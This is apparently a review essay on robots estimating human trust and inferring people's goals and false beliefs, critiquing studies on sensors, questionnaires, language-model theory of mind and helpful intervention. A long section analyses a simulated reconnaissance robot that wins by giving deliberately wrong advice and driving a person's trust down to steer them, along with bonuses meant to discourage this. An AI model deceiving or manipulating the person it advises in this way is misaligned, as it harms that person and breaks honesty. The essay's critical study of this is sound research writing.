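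The other indicators are how far the head moves from its starting point, how gently the arm's path curves, and how much attention the person pays to the task and to the robot's gripper. The system had no eye tracker, so it estimated gaze from the direction of the head, tilted by ten degrees. Campagna and colleagues dropped attention to the gripper because it was highly correlated with attention to the task (0.65). For each comparison of two cycles, the model receives the difference in the average value of each indicator they kept.

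Some of these indicators change with the robot's settings even if the person does the same thing. Someone who lifts the beaker one second after the arm starts has a reaction time of 0.20 when the movement takes 5 seconds and 0.10 when it takes 10. Smoothness changes even more. If the arm follows the same path with the same pattern of speeding up and slowing down, but takes twice as long, J falls to 1/32 of its value, so the smoothness score largely measures how slow the movement is.

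The model may partly be learning whether people prefer a faster or slower arm, which the robot could learn from its own settings without watching anyone. Campagna and colleagues compared four classifiers, but none used only the three settings, so we can't tell how much the person's movement adds to the prediction.

### How good are the predictions?

The best model was a voting classifier, which combines the predictions of a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. It was right 84.07% of the time, while the three models scored between 80% and 81% on their own.

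Campagna and colleagues had only 210 real comparisons to train on, so they generated 630 synthetic ones. They drew each indicator at random from a bell curve fitted to the real data and labelled each synthetic comparison by a majority vote of its five nearest real neighbours. They then added more synthetic examples to make the two labels equally common. They describe doing all this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set apparently included synthetic comparisons.

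This makes the 84% hard to interpret, because most of the labels came from a nearest-neighbour rule, which a classifier can learn fairly easily. Suppose three quarters of the test cases were synthetic. If the classifier got 90% of those right, its accuracy on the real comparisons was about 66%. If it got 95% of them right, its accuracy on the real comparisons was only about 51%, which is close to chance.

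Balancing the labels also hides how well a simple guess would do in an actual session. If the settings came in random order and a person's tastes were consistent, the new setting would beat the old favourite in only about 2.4 of 15 comparisons, so a robot that always guessed "the old one" would be right 84% of the time. The guess may well be less accurate in practice, because the optimiser presumably finds good settings faster than chance, but a useful model still has to do better than it.

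The test also mixed comparisons from the same people into the training and test data, so it does not show how well the model works for someone new. That matters because people differed in what their movements meant. Campagna and colleagues used SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, and found that reaction time and attention to the task were the most influential indicators. One participant tended to prefer the new setting when paying more attention to the task, while another tended to prefer it when paying less.

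Across all participants, a closer match between hand and robot speed was associated with preferring the new setting, which fits Webb and Hunt's finding about people and robots moving in step. People who moved more also tended to prefer the new setting, while freezing was associated with preferring the old one. Smoother motion was not consistently associated with preferring the new setting. Campagna and colleagues suggest that participants may have liked quick, direct movements, which would make sense if smoothness mostly measures slowness.

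They left use in live control for future work. They plan to compute a running trust score by adding up the indicators, each weighted by its influence and given a plus or minus sign according to its trend. But reaction time has no single trend in the pooled data, since both clear decreases and large increases went with preferring the old setting. A weighted sum can't represent that, though a score fitted to one person might avoid the problem.

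### Brain, skin and heart

Bodily signals could in principle reveal a change in trust that doesn't show in a person's movements. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Skin conductance rises with sweating and so reflects arousal, which can come from distrust but also from effort, surprise or a difficult task.

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to build a real-time trust sensor from these two signals in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*. Participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector and pressed a button to trust or distrust each of its reports. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another. Each of the 45 people in the analysis had their own classifier. Average accuracy was 71.22% when every classifier used the same 12 features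 of the signals. Choosing the features separately for each person raised the average to 78.55%, with accuracy ranging from 62% for one person to 100% for others.

Akash and colleagues labelled everything in the reliable block as trust and everything in the faulty block as distrust, instead of taking labels from the participants. They did this after an online experiment had shown that people's responses followed this pattern on average. The classifier therefore learned to tell the two blocks apart. Because the blocks ran consecutively, anything that drifted over the session, such as fatigue or the contact between electrode and skin, could have helped it distinguish them.

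The recording conditions would also be hard to reproduce at a workbench. The researchers cleaned the scalp with alcohol, applied electrode cream, kept the room at 22 to 23 °C and asked participants to keep their hands still on the desk, which someone holding a beaker under a robot arm can't do. Webb and Hunt also expect such sensors to be unavailable in teams that form at short notice.

More recent studies use equipment that is easier to wear. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, recorded heart activity, skin conductance and shoulder-muscle activity while 30 people took turns stacking blocks with an autonomous robot. The participants placed their blocks by steering the arm from a keyboard and filled in Muir's trust questionnaire after each block. The model sorted participants' trust into three levels with 81.1% accuracy and into seven levels with 74.3%.

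Much of that accuracy did not require body sensors. A model using only the tower's crookedness, judged from camera images, reached 73.1% accuracy on the three levels, while one using only bodily signals reached 78.5%. Adding bodily signals to the camera measure therefore raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, to 81.1%.

The signals may also have tracked mental workload instead of trust. Participants' trust and workload were both highest in the hardest version of the task, where they worked from inverted camera images. A heart or skin sensor that responded only to workload would still have helped to predict trust. In a task where higher workload lowered trust, the same model could predict high trust when trust was low.

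Green and Iqbal (2025), in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*, report a much higher figure, 97.5%. Thirty people supervised a robot arm assembling toy sandwiches while they solved word searches. They wore a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, and glasses that tracked their gaze. For half of the participants, the robot put an ingredient in the wrong place in the last two of its four sandwiches.

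Participants rated their trust once after each four-minute task, so there were only 120 ratings. Green and Iqbal cut the recordings into 30-second windows, each starting ten seconds after the last, and gave every window in a task the same rating. Each task therefore produced about 22 windows, with neighbouring windows sharing two thirds of their data. If some of a task's windows are in the training data and others are in the test data, a classifier can score well by matching them on the person's skin temperature during that session. A score of 97.5% would be much less impressive on windows from tasks in the training data than on people who were not in it.

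EEG remains difficult to use at work even with newer methods. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied predictions about people working with robots, though not about trust. Adding EEG to the other sensors reduced the average error but made some individual predictions worse, so they trained a second model to decide case by case whether to use EEG. They also found that predictions were better with the correct EEG recording than with one from another moment. Trust researchers could run a similar check by swapping signals between people at the same stage of a task, which would preserve the task's difficulty but remove the individual's own reaction.

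### Where people look

Eye tracking shows what a person is monitoring, which is more closely related to reliance than to arousal. In a simulated drone mission from 2019, people looked at the automation more often and for longer when it was right 50% of the time than when it was right 95% of the time. This is consistent with people checking on machines they distrust.

Gaze indicates trust most clearly when people don't have to watch the robot. Green and Iqbal's participants, for example, could turn to their word searches instead. At the chemical workbench, people had to watch the beakers to avoid a spill, however much they trusted the arm. Head direction is also a crude substitute for gaze, because people can glance at a gripper without turning their heads. Eye-tracking glasses solve that problem, but everyone at the workbench has to wear them.

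### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers want to replace questionnaires with sensors because questionnaires interrupt the task. Webb and Hunt would use pop-up surveys to calibrate other measures in experiments, but think the surveys would be unwelcome on a real mission. But a sensor calibrated against a questionnaire also reproduces its faults. If the ratings partly reflect something other than trust, a model that predicts the ratings more accurately will reproduce that part more accurately too.

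One fault of trust questionnaires is that people interpret the items differently. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark and colleagues examined whether people think the items apply to robots. According to Webb and Hunt, the study found that people have different mental models of robots, can define the same word differently, and may find some questions ambiguous.

Skipping items can distort an average trust score. Suppose two people both rate a robot arm 6 out of 7 for ability and think sincerity doesn't apply to it. One skips the moral items, which leaves an average of 6. The other rates the arm 3 on them, because a machine can't be sincere, which brings the average to 4.5 if the two halves of the questionnaire count equally. They have the same opinion of the robot, but an estimator trained on their scores would learn to predict different levels of trust.

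Malle and Ullman separate trust in a robot's performance from moral trust. They cut their scale from 62 items to 32 and then to 16. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists a measure of the scale's reliability (whether answers to its items are consistent) but no test of its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Probably only the performance items matter for an arm that pours chemicals, but the moral items matter too for a home robot that can share what it overhears.

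### Two scales for one robot

Even scales without an explicit moral part can produce different results for the same robot. The pilot experiment in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* had people solve a mystery about a missing robot by talking to a small social robot that ran without a hidden human operator. For some participants, the robot was responsive and offered encouragement and help when they seemed stuck or frustrated. For the others, it was neutral and gave little more than direct answers. Of 29 participants, 24 were eligible for the main analysis. In the other five sessions, speech recognition failed so often that conversation was impossible.

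Afterwards, participants filled in shortened and adapted versions of two trust scales. On the TI-HRC, which was designed for industrial robots, they answered questions about their experience of working with the robot, such as whether its movements made them uneasy. On the TPS-HRI, they judged its performance, such as what percentage of the time it was reliable. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows figures adjusted for participants' language background and prior attitudes to robots.

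| Scale | Neutral robot | Responsive robot | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-HRC | 39 | 67 | 16.3 |
| TPS-HRI | 59 | 77 | 14.2 |

The responsive robot scores higher than the neutral one on both scales, and after adjustment the differences are nearly the same size. But the neutral robot scores 20 points lower on the TI-HRC than on the TPS-HRI. If it were programmed to ask for help whenever trust fell below 50, it would ask under the TI-HRC and carry on under the TPS-HRI, with the same people and the same conversation. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the scale it was set on. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, since participants clicked one of five options on the TI-HRC and moved a slider on the TPS-HRI.

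In the pilot, communication breakdowns also appeared to reduce the responsive robot's advantage more on the TI-HRC than on the TPS-HRI, with estimated effects of −6.0 and −1.1 points. This is only a trend, because the 95% intervals (about −23 to 11 and −19 to 16) both include zero and overlap almost completely.

Neither scale's total score was significantly related to task performance. Scores on both were higher when the robot expressed more empathy. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84% of turns versus 68%, so people may have had good reason to trust it more. Still, a model trained to predict these ratings from sensor data could learn to detect whether someone enjoyed the robot's company, which is a poor guide to whether they will let it do something hazardous, such as pouring acid, next to their hand.

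## Robots that infer hidden goals and false beliefs before they help

A person can trust a robot completely and still get poor help if the robot fails to infer their goals or false beliefs. For example, a table-clearing arm could take away a glass that someone was about to fill. Inferring these goals and beliefs is a first-order problem, whereas estimating trust, as the robot in the *ToP-ToM* card game does, is a second-order one. Several recent robots use large language models to infer goals and beliefs.

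### Building one structure from two private views

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm and a person build a structure together from nine coloured pieces, in a task based on the game La Boca. They face each other across a grid four cells wide, deep and high. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side, and the structure has to match both pictures and use every piece. They take turns placing or removing a piece, and they can talk.

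A piece near the robot hides whatever is behind it from the robot, but the person may still see what is hidden. The robot can therefore complete its own view while spoiling the person's.

The task is a decentralised POMDP, in which two decision makers each know something the other doesn't. Solving it exactly is impractical, so the team used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to approximate both the inference and the planning. They chose a small model to keep delays and costs down. The model picks a subgoal and proposes a move. An ordinary program then checks whether the move is possible, though not whether it is a good one, by confirming that the piece is available, fits in the grid, overlaps nothing and has support underneath. If the move fails the check, the model receives the reason and tries again.

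### From a move to a belief about the target

The robot starts with four candidate pictures, each with a probability of 0.25. Three are pictures a participant might have, and the fourth is a decoy. For each candidate, the language model predicts what someone aiming for that picture would plausibly do. It then compares these predictions with the person's actual moves and scores how well each candidate fits. The scores serve as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

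Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move scores 0.6 for picture A and 0.2 for each of the other three. The new probability of A is

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

If the next move has the same scores, the probability of A rises to 0.75. The robot can then avoid placements that would spoil picture A.

A more conventional method assumes that the person plans almost optimally, and it may have to solve a separate planning problem for every candidate. The language model replaces that calculation with a guess about how people behave, which takes much less computation, but nothing guarantees that a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% probability. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work.

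In the experiment, the average probability assigned to the correct picture rose after each update. But a household robot would face a much harder problem than choosing among four pictures, because the person's real goal might not be on its list of possibilities.

### Three robots and five participants

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in random order. One version inferred the person's picture. Another had the same planner and could hold the same kind of conversation, but did not estimate the picture. The third followed a policy the team had trained by reinforcement learning, in which two simulated builders practised together and earned rewards for progress toward both pictures. Participants rated their trust on the TPS-HRI before the experiment, averaging 68.6, and again after working with each robot.

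| | With goal inference | Without goal inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 5.2 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Participants who finished | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average trust afterwards | 84.9 | 81.1 | 57.1 |

Four participants gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average of 10.2 mostly describes unfinished structures.

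That robot could do the task in simulation, where two reinforcement-learning builders finished all ten of their runs, in five steps on average. But a reinforcement-learning builder paired with a language-model planner never finished within the 15-step limit. The robot had apparently learned to cooperate with a partner that behaved like itself, but people behave differently. Two language-model planners finished only 60% of their runs together, while every participant finished with a language-model robot, so the people probably did much of the coordinating.

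The large gap between the reinforcement-learning robot and the others is weak evidence about the effect of goal inference, because the language-model robots could also talk. The comparison that isolates goal inference is between averages of 5.2 and 6.4 steps, a difference of six steps in total across the five participants. One slow session could account for most of that difference. The 3.8-point difference in trust is also small.

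The task may have left little room for improvement. If a step includes one turn by each partner, nine pieces take at least five steps, so the robot with goal inference was already close to the minimum. It also updated its estimate only every two steps, which left the second update almost no time to affect the outcome. A longer task with more possible goals would be a better test.

### When a false belief needs correcting

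People also need help when they know what they want but are wrong about the world. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, where a robot watches a simulated person and decides whether to step in. In one example, David doesn't know that his apple is in the refrigerator. While he is busy with something else, his mistake does no harm and the robot should do nothing. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should bring it to him.

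A false belief therefore justifies help only if it is blocking what the person is doing now. The robot has to work out whether it is, and then find the smallest action that would remove the obstacle. Webb and Hunt's trust satisficing applies the same restraint to mistaken trust.

Zhang and colleagues' system, MindClaw, keeps a table with separate entries for where things are and where each person thinks they are. After each observation, a dispatcher chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person's beliefs and goals, generate an action or do nothing. It uses rules drawn from earlier successes and failures for clear cases and a language model for the rest.

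| System | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed out when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(The abstract gives 36.63% for MindClaw's timely interventions.)

The most common error was doing nothing. OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, never acted in any episode, so it scored 100% for staying out and 0% for stepping in. Zhang and colleagues average these two scores, which gives OneThinker 50%, only five points behind GPT-5.4.

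The differences in the middle column are small but important because people don't need help most of the time. Suppose a person needs help in 20 of 1,000 episodes. At the rates in the table, MindClaw would help on time about seven times and interrupt needlessly about once. GPT-5.4 would help on time about twice and interrupt needlessly about five times, so the person would mostly experience it as a nuisance.

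MindClaw's remaining errors seem to come both from missing when people need help and from failing to provide it. It completed far fewer tasks than it stepped into on time, so it often recognised a need but failed to meet it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rules, the dispatcher did nothing in 60.55% of the cases where it should have recorded a person's belief, and task completion fell to 3.06%. Without the belief table, completion fell to zero. A robot that doesn't record where David thinks the apple is can't tell that he is looking in the wrong place.

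### Speaking only when it matters

Roboticists thought of tracking a partner's beliefs well before they could use language models to do it. In 2016, Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami built a robot that estimated what its partner knew while the two carried out a shared plan. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes that robot as giving targeted information when necessary. The robot in Devin's doctoral thesis, *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (2017), likewise communicates when its partner's beliefs about the plan differ from its own.

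Suppose a robot salts the cooking water and puts the lid on while its partner is out of the room. Salted water looks like plain water, so the partner may add salt again. A robot that tracks its partner's beliefs can mention the salt when the partner comes back, and needn't mention the lid because the partner can see it.

Devin and Alami's robot dealt with such gaps only as they arose during the task. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) considers them beforehand and decides whether and when to communicate. A robot that plans ahead could also leave the salt until its partner returns, so it wouldn't need to explain anything.

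### Is a language model's theory of mind an illusion?

A language model could spare designers from spelling out what people can see and infer in every situation, but only if its judgements are reliable. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tests whether GPT-4 can tell a robot how a human observer would perceive its behaviour. In one of the 20 situations, a Fetch robot picks up a block and takes a step to the left. One possible destination is on the left and the other is on the right, so an observer can tell where the robot is going.

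GPT-4's answers to the plain questions were close to those of 100 human participants. Verma and colleagues then made changes that shouldn't confuse anyone who understands the observer's position:

- **Uninformative context.** They added irrelevant information, such as a label calling the robot "not legible" that the observer can't read. GPT-4 did worse on all four types of behaviour they studied.
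- **Inconsistent belief.** They stated that the observer could not see the robot, which makes "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 cases right.
- **Conviction.** They asked each question ten times, and GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no.

The conviction test is the weakest, because the switching that Verma and colleagues describe came at the model's most random setting, where some inconsistency is expected. The inconsistent-belief test is more damaging, though people didn't do perfectly on it either. Of 20 people who watched a blurred video of a real Fetch robot, 75% chose "can't say" and 25% chose "no". "No" is defensible, since a movement nobody can see doesn't reveal a goal. The video also covered only one of the 20 situations. Still, the gap between 75% and one in 20 is too wide for these objections to explain.

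Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 on new variations of false-belief stories. The models handled most of them, but nearly all failed on two kinds of change. In one story, someone moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while its owner is out. Claude predicted that the owner would look on the chest, as in the classic test. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the difference, presumably that the flower is in plain view, is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A robot that made this mistake would interrupt people to tell them where to find things they could already see.

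More reasoning doesn't always help a model infer beliefs. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 to 0.693 as they raised its reasoning effort. The test included beliefs about beliefs up to the fourth order, a depth robots seldom need. The researchers also generally limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of the failures may be answers that were cut off.

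A robot also has to act on what it infers. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of language-model agents in a simulated house, gave each agent different information and limited their messages. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew. Typical failures included withholding information that a partner needed.

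Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report a belief without being able to use it. But they generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that models had failed to complete, which makes that result more likely. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern, completing 39.2% of its attempts but answering only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) also provides evidence against the view that language models are generally unable to act on beliefs. Models had to plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. Going by the reported statistics, GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in about 55%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 35%. Models from the same year differed too much to support a single conclusion about language models in general.

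Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced how the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers false-belief questions. Some of its components detect when any representation no longer matches the current state of the world, whether it is an outdated belief or an outdated photograph. So the model seems to rely at least partly on a general mechanism rather than one specific to minds. Such a mechanism may be all a robot needs to help David find his apple, because MindClaw's table also works by comparing a recorded belief with a recorded fact.

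### Do people want help they didn't ask for?

A robot may correctly infer that a person needs help and still annoy them by acting on it. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 20 people built a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched parts on command. The researchers hid one piece so that everyone would get stuck. Participants could say "need help" to reach a human assistant outside the room.

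Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it, and two never asked. In interviews, 13 said they worried about bothering the assistant, and seven feared that the assistant would judge them.

A robot that offered help could save people those two minutes, but it would have to choose when to offer. Participants showed signs of needing help, such as pausing or looking around, for 28% of the session, yet they made only 27 requests in total. They resolved most of their hesitations themselves, so a robot that offered help at every pause would constantly interrupt them.

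Participants were more open to unsolicited help from a robot than from a person. With a human assistant, 14 preferred to ask for help and six preferred the assistant to step in. With a robot, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of it stepping in, so some liked both. Nine worried about help coming too soon, and one pointed out that an experienced worker would want the robot to wait longer.

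They also had views on how much help to give. Seven preferred hints to complete help, and five of those wanted the robot to point to the missing piece instead of fetching it. By that standard, MindHelper's robot does too much when it brings David the apple, since it could simply point to the refrigerator. (Fetching makes more sense for the wheelchair users who appear in some of the scenarios.)

None of the participants received help from a robot, so they were guessing at what they would prefer, and they did so just after a task designed to get them stuck. San Martin and colleagues propose using a real robot to compare help on request with unsolicited help.

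### How displayed theory of mind affects trust

People may also trust a robot differently once they see that it takes their beliefs into account. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction. The review reports that people view robots with theory of mind more positively (Mou and colleagues, 2020) and consider robots that reason about human beliefs more helpful and socially competent (Shvo and colleagues, 2022). Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that people also regard such robots as more trustworthy.

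Bauer and colleagues point out that many of these experiments had fewer than 100 participants or didn't report the number. None of the eight studies examined whether the explanations matched the system's internal reasoning. This is a serious gap if the explanations raise trust, because a robot that only sounds as if it understands someone could gain the same trust without helping any better.

Romeo, McKenna and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that a robot's display of theory of mind made people more careful about its advice. This is consistent with the more favourable ratings, because someone can think well of a robot and still check what it recommends.

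Whether the extra care is an improvement depends on which advice people reject. Suppose they previously accepted 90% of a robot's good advice and 60% of its bad advice. If they now accept 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, their reliance is better calibrated. If they now accept 60% of the good and 30% of the bad, they have only become more reluctant to listen, and a robot that is usually right will be less useful to them.

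## A reconnaissance robot that gains by giving bad advice

How people reject a robot's advice can determine whether the robot does better by being honest. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person searching buildings for threats. The robot does best by giving correct advice if a distrustful person ignores it, but scores higher by giving wrong advice if the person does the opposite of what it recommends. In the second case, the robot also lowers the person's trust further, because distrust makes them easier to steer.

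### The mission and its costs

The person and the robot search 15 sites in a town. At each site the robot goes in first, scans for threats, and recommends that the person either wear heavy protective gear or go without. The person decides, searches the site and finds out whether there was a threat. Each outcome has a health cost and a time cost. With the weights that Guo and colleagues use (1 for health and 0.2 for time), the totals are:

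| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

If a threat has probability d, the average loss is 50 + 11d with gear and 6 + 104d without it. Wearing gear is better when d is above about 0.47.

The probability of a threat at each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person starts with a rough intelligence report on each site, and an accurate robot's scan improves on it considerably. When the probability is 0.5, the report is typically off by about 0.29 and the scan by about 0.07.

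Trust follows the Beta model from the drone case, with a gain of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. A recommendation succeeds if it matches what is in the building, whether or not the person followed it.

### Ignoring the advice or doing the opposite

Guo and colleagues compare two trust-behaviour models. In both, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. Under the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice uses their own judgement, and the probability that they wear gear equals the threat probability in the intelligence report. Under the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

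Suppose the probability of a threat after the scan is 6%, so that going without gear loses about 12 points on average and wearing it loses about 51. Suppose also that the person's trust in the robot is one third. Under the reverse-psychology model, a person correctly advised to go without gear does so only a third of the time, for an average loss of 38 points. If the robot wrongly recommends gear, the person goes without it two thirds of the time, and the average loss falls by 13 points to 25.

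Now suppose the person ignores advice they distrust, and would go without gear 70% of the time if left alone. Correct advice raises that to 80%, and wrong advice lowers it to 47%. The average loss is about 20 points with correct advice and 33 with wrong advice, so correct advice saves 13 points.

Under reverse psychology, correct advice leads to the better action with probability t, the human's trust in the robot, and wrong advice does so with probability 1 − t. Wrong advice is therefore more effective whenever trust is below 0.5. Under disuse, recommending an action makes it more likely, or has no effect if trust is zero, so the robot never gains by recommending the worse action.

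### Why the robot drives trust lower

A robot has the least influence over an oppositional person when trust is at 0.5, because the person is then equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite. At zero trust, the robot could steer the person as completely as at full trust by recommending the action it rates worse. Low trust is therefore useful to the robot, which can lower trust further by giving wrong advice.

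This route is quicker because the gain for failures is larger than the gain for successes. For someone at (100, 100) in the Beta model, a success raises trust by 0.024 and a failure lowers it by 0.045. The robot's best policy is therefore to mislead the person even when trust is slightly above 0.5, except at the last site, where no later decision depends on trust.

Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation could undermine the partnership in the long run, for instance because the person stops using the robot. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include this effect, and within it a longer mission only strengthens the case for lying. Even a perfect estimate of the danger gives the right recommendation only about 75% of the time, so the person's trust would settle at 0.60 in an honest robot and at 0.14 in one that always recommends the worse action. An oppositional person would then take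 the better action 60% of the time with the honest robot and 86% with the dishonest one.

### The scores

Guo and colleagues ran each combination of robot and person 10,000 times. The table gives the average results for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better. The bonus is an extra reward for gaining trust.

| Robot expects the person to | Person actually | Score | Final trust | Score with bonus | Final trust with bonus |
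|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | does the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| do the opposite | ignores advice | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| ignore advice | does the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |
| ignore advice | ignores advice | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

A robot that expects to be ignored gives honest advice. With an oppositional person, the misleading robot scores 110 points more than the honest one, or about seven points per site. When trust starts at 0.67, the two robots score almost the same, at −798 and −801.

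These comparisons leave out a robot that says nothing. Under the study's payoffs, a person who relied only on the intelligence report would average about −735, better than the −768 the team achieves when the robot successfully manipulates an oppositional person. The misleading robot would outperform a silent one only after trust fell below about 0.17, which would take more than 50 sites. Like the table-clearing arm that had to reach for the glass, this robot has no way to defer, and much of the apparent benefit of lying comes from requiring it to recommend something at every site.

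### The cost of expecting the wrong reaction

When the robot expects opposition from a person who ignores distrusted advice, the team scores −809 instead of −711, a loss of 98 points. The reverse mistake loses 110 points. For a designer who cared only about the score, expecting opposition would be worthwhile only if at least 47% of distrustful people opposed the robot's advice. Expecting opposition would also leave trust at 0.22 instead of 0.48, whichever kind of person the robot met.

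The robot could correct its mistake during the mission, but the simulated one doesn't, because it updates its estimate of trust from whether its recommendations were right and doesn't use whether the person followed them. Suppose trust stays near one third and the person's own judgement would match the advice half the time. Someone who ignores distrusted advice would then comply at about 10 of the 15 sites, and someone who opposes it at about five. Ten compliances would be 32 times as likely from the first person as from the second, so one mission would usually be enough to tell them apart.

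A single refusal reveals much less because, with only two options, someone who rejects the advice on its merits makes the same choice as someone who rejects it out of spite.

The evidence that people do the opposite of what a distrusted machine recommends is weak. Guo and colleagues cite a 2011 psychology paper on reverse psychology, in which people ask others for the opposite of what they want. The paper shows that some people try this tactic, but not that a soldier would take off protective gear because a distrusted robot recommended wearing it.

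The drone that advised 45 people in Bhat and colleagues' experiment also assumed that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it advised, and its planner's bonus for trust shrank as the mission went on. The experiment didn't test that assumption, which may have affected the results. The planner had more reason to give bad advice to people whose estimated trust was low, so some of the participants classed as disbelievers may have had good grounds for doubting it.

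*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, replaces reverse psychology with a version of the disuse model. In this version, a simulated person who doesn't follow the advice usually picks whichever action they expect to be better. If the robot and the person have the same values, this removes the incentive to manipulate without any bonus for trust. A robot that gives more weight to saving time than the person does could still recommend risks the person wouldn't choose to take.

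Twelve engineering students tried three versions of this robot and trusted it most when it learned how they weighed health against time and adopted those weights as its own. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports a larger pair of experiments with 54 people, in which this advantage appeared only when the robot began with no information about people's preferences. When it began with a good estimate of what people typically want, adapting to each person brought no clear benefit. These experiments support learning people's values when a robot has no good default, but they don't show which trust-behaviour model is right.

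### Paying the robot to gain trust

To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus each time a recommendation proves correct. Their formula makes the bonus worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing by the last.

The bonus lowers the score only slightly when trust starts high. When an oppositional person starts at 0.33, it lowers the score from −768 to −833, erasing more than half of the robot's gain from lying. Trust rises only to 0.35, so the robot must still be misleading the person fairly often. The bonus is more useful when the robot's model of the person is wrong. If the person actually ignores distrusted advice, the bonus raises the score from −809 to −763.

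The size of the bonus was a guess. In a follow-up, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to set it so that the team never loses more than a chosen number of points, ε. They use a potential function Φ, which assigns a value to each state of trust, and pay the robot

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

after every site, where γ is the discount factor. When these payments are discounted and added up over a mission of N sites, all the intermediate terms cancel:

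total bonus = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state)

In their version, Φ is proportional to α, the person's accumulated good experience. Apart from a constant, the total is then ε/N for every correct recommendation. The robot can earn at most ε this way, so it never has a reason to give up more than ε of the task reward.

The formula also helps explain the simulation results. If the mission has 15 sites, the robot receives 2 points per correct recommendation when ε is 30. That is far less than the 13 points that wrong advice saved in the example above, and the robot still misled people in many states. When ε is 300, the reward rises to 20 points, and the robot gave honest advice in most states.

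But a limit of 300 guarantees very little, because the whole discounted cost of a mission can't exceed about 510 at the earlier simulation's average of about 51 points a site. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, but a designer who wants a tight guarantee would have to accept more manipulation. The method can also reward the robot for moving trust toward a target level instead of increasing it, which would suit a robot that people already overtrust.

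### A card game with a hidden advantage

*ToP-ToM* describes a similar problem in a simulated version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and states what they are, and the player decides whether to challenge the claim. A robot on the player's side advises the player whether to challenge. The robot always knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the player is unaware that the robot has this knowledge.

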